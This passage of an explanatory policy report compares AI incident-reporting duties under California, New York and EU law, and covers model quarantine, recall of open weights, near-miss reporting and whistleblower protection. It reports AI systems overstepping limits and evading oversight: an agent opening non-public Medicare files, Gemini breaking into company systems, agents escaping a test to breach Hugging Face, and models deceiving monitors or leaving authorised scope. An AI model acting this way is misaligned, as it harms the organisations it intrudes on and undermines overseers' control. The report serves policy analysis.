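- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
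- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt or any property is damaged. In both states, the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with less revenue that trains a large enough model must still report, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't.

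For the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the harms listed in the section on the AI Act, such as a death or serious harm to property. That definition has no billion-dollar minimum. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show compliance, turns "without undue delay" into fixed limits. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, gives these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

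- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

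### Weights, prompts and settings

The first trigger in the state laws covers one kind of tampering, an unauthorised change to the weights. Both laws define a weight as a number that training adjusts, which leaves out system prompts, filters and approval settings. Suppose that an employee of a large developer alters its chatbot without permission:

| What the employee changes | What happens | Must the developer report it? |
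|---|---|---|
| The weights | A user follows wrong advice about a medicine and is injured | Yes |
| The weights | The chatbot gives the same advice, but nobody follows it | No |
| The system prompt | A user follows the same advice and is injured | Probably not |
| A filter for dangerous requests | The chatbot helps somebody make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Yes, as a catastrophic harm |

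The same person suffers the same injury in the first and third cases. The law treats the cases differently because the employee altered a different part of the system in each, even though the prompt is the easier part to change. A law against tampering in general would cover any unauthorised change to a safeguard, but lawmakers in California and New York seem to have been more concerned with stolen or sabotaged models.

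Neither law defines "unauthorized". A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service clearly has permission, but it is less clear whether someone who downloads an open model and removes its safety training in breach of its licence has made an "unauthorized" modification. New York's governor expected some reports to concern altered copies. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. That wording is not in the amended Act.

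Customers who only run a model have no duty to report under either law. If a shopper is burned after following advice about a swollen battery from the electronics retailer's fine-tuned chatbot, the retailer can use the public reporting form but doesn't have to. The agencies must review reports from developers and may ignore those from anyone else. The developer may therefore never hear of the injury, and its time limit for reporting starts only once it has.

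The reporting duty in Article 55 depends on the harm rather than on which part changed, so a new system prompt that leads to a death can trigger it just as altered weights can. Under the Code, developers should also analyse the root cause, including any failure or circumvention of safeguards, so the final report should mention a filter that somebody had switched off. But Article 55 applies only to the model's provider. An operator that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning exceeds the one-third computing threshold, though operators of high-risk systems have their own duties under Articles 26 and 73. The Code partly fills this gap, since developers should tell customers and users how to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

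### OpenAI and the Australian government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to Fischer and Presta, it sent the notification to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. In October one of its executives told a parliamentary hearing that the response was "not good enough".

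An early report may be wrong and may alarm people about files that nobody opened, which is a reason to investigate first. But the reporting rules already allow for early mistakes and gaps, since California and New York let a developer amend its report and the first report under the Code doesn't need a root-cause analysis. A two-line message in August, with the portal's name and the date, would have let the Australian government check its own logs while they were still recent.

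For comparison, if OpenAI discovered the access on 10 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 13 August, the Code's five-day deadline on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 25 August. Probably none of these deadlines applied, because New York's law had not taken effect, nobody appears to have been injured, and the portal was in Australia.

Complying with these rules might not have helped Australia much, because the reports go to regulators and none of the rules expressly requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered. California's agency may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. In this case, a duty to notify the affected organisation directly would have been more useful than a shorter deadline for telling California.

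Google, like OpenAI, delayed disclosure. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

### Did OpenAI have to report to the EU?

OpenAI also dealt with EU authorities over three other incidents in 2026. It reported two of them, and it is uncertain whether the law required a report for any of the three.

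The first was the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful that it was reportable, because it caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and arguably no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

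OpenAI's signature on the Code strengthens the case for reporting, because the Code expressly lists cyberattacks. But the Code is voluntary and can't by itself widen the Act's definition. A company that hadn't signed would have a better argument for not reporting the same breach.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. That seems a sensible aim, since the harm to an outside company doesn't depend on whether the model was on sale, but no court has confirmed that the Act's wording supports that reading.

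The second incident was less serious. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems exchanged messages on a German wiki for software developers, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but declined to say when. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), published by a compliance training firm, finds that the episode probably involved none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more.

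OpenAI filed no formal report on the third incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

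The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents because it considered what they had volunteered inadequate. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

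### What quarantine means for a model

A developer can't lock a model in a cupboard, but it can stop some or all of the ways people use it. The options differ in whom they protect:

| Action | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | The fault spreading to a new version | Versions already in use stay the same |
| Suspend internal use | Harm through the developer's own staff, tests and agents | Customers can still run the model |
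| Restrict functions | Particular actions, such as opening websites | The model can still give harmful answers |
| Withdraw it from customers | Further use on the developer's servers | Customers lose a service they may need |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that the new version introduced | The earlier version may have the same fault, or others |

In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model before release is much easier than withdrawing one that thousands of companies depend on. xAI's shutdown of the Grok bot in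 July 2025 is closer to a public withdrawal, though Grok's users mostly lost entertainment rather than a business system.

None of these actions preserves the evidence. To do that, the developer has to keep an exact copy of the faulty version, including its weights, system prompt, tools and settings, along with the logs. The Code warns that such information may already be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, so it asks developers to start keeping records beforehand and retain them for at least five years. Continuing to train the only copy of a suspect model would destroy evidence, as would resetting the hospital's syringe pump.

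Withdrawing a model also creates work for operators. If the developer replaces the model behind the retailer's chatbot overnight, the retailer has to test the chatbot's refusals and battery advice again. Returning to a version the retailer has already tested is less disruptive. A developer should therefore keep at least one earlier version ready to run and tell customers which version they are getting.

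Since August, the Commission has also had the power to recall models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The two state laws give officials no explicit power to order a developer to withdraw a model after an incident, even when they have received a report that the model is dangerous.

### Why published copies stay in use

A developer can withdraw a model when customers use it through the developer's servers. Customers who download an open model have their own copy of the weights, which they can run without the developer's permission, even on a computer with no internet connection. Tesla could disable Full Self-Driving remotely because its cars still accepted its updates, but developers have no such link to downloaded weights.

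A developer can remove the file from its own page, ask hosting companies to do the same, warn users and publish a corrected version. These steps help when operators want a safe model. Suppose 20,000 operators have downloaded a faulty model. Even if 95% replace it within a month, 1,000 will still have the old copy. Some may not have heard the warning, and others may prefer the old model because of the fault, for example if it answers dangerous requests.

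Many copies will also have changed by then. Operators may have compressed the model, fine-tuned it or published their own version under another name. A list of hashes would identify only the unchanged copies, so the developer can't count all the affected copies or repair them all.

A legal order to recall an open model can stop the developer from distributing it, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Testing before publication therefore matters more than it does for a model available only through the developer's own service. Openness also helps safety, because outsiders can examine the weights, find the fault and test a repair without waiting for the developer.

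### Reporting faults before anyone is hurt

The strongest reason to report minor faults is that serious accidents are rare, and several developers may see early signs of the same problem. Suppose that five developers use the same software to isolate agents during tests, and each has two unexplained escapes a year that hurt nobody. A developer that knows only about its own two may not think they justify a long investigation. If all ten were reported to one place, investigators could see that the shared software was the likely cause.

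None of the three regimes routinely collects reports like these. The Code defines a *near miss* as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A developer may have to reassess its risks after near misses, and must include any related pattern of them when it reports a serious incident, but it doesn't have to report them on their own. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and promised a framework.

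Pilots, controllers and others in US aviation can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which runs the reporting system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

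AI developers have weaker protection. The Code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't promise that the report won't be used against the company. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The AI Office receives the reports and also investigates the companies that send them. California and New York exempt reports from public records requests, but their officials can pass them to other agencies. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, so its lawyers have good reason to review each report closely before the company sends it.

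Disclosure can also do harm. A detailed description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the weakness. Too many reports can make the important ones hard to find. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 reports a month and spends two hours on each, which takes 4,000 hours, or the work of about 27 people. If staff instead sort each report in five minutes and spend 40 hours on each of the most worrying 1%, they need about 970 hours, or between six and seven people. They will miss some dangerous faults this way, but if they tried to read every report closely, they might never get to the dangerous ones.

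Because of these drawbacks, reports should be short and confidential, but developers should still make them. A minor-fault report could include the model version, the safeguard that failed, any recent change and the developer's best guess at the cause. A body separate from the regulator could collect the reports, warn other developers and publish the patterns without names. Developers should be protected when they report faults promptly and in good faith, but not in cases of serious harm or a deliberate cover-up. Like the FDA's device reports, these reports would help identify hazards but not measure failure rates, because a careful developer may report more faults than a careless one.

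### Protection for staff

A company's report depends on someone inside it speaking up. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or retaliating against a *covered employee*, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

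Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because the company usually holds the relevant records.

SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident to determine which employees it covers than to determine what a company must report. The wider definition also includes unauthorised changes to model weights that damage property.

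The RAISE Act has no comparable section on staff. The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said this left gaps and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office. The Office opened one that November.

California's special protection for employees who report problems is aimed at catastrophic risks, so it may not cover reports of ordinary faults. An engineer who reported that a colleague had secretly changed a chatbot's prompt would probably not be covered unless the change broke the Act or created a catastrophic risk. General employment law might protect the engineer if the change was illegal. If the change was legal but made the chatbot less safe, the engineer would depend largely on the company's own policy.
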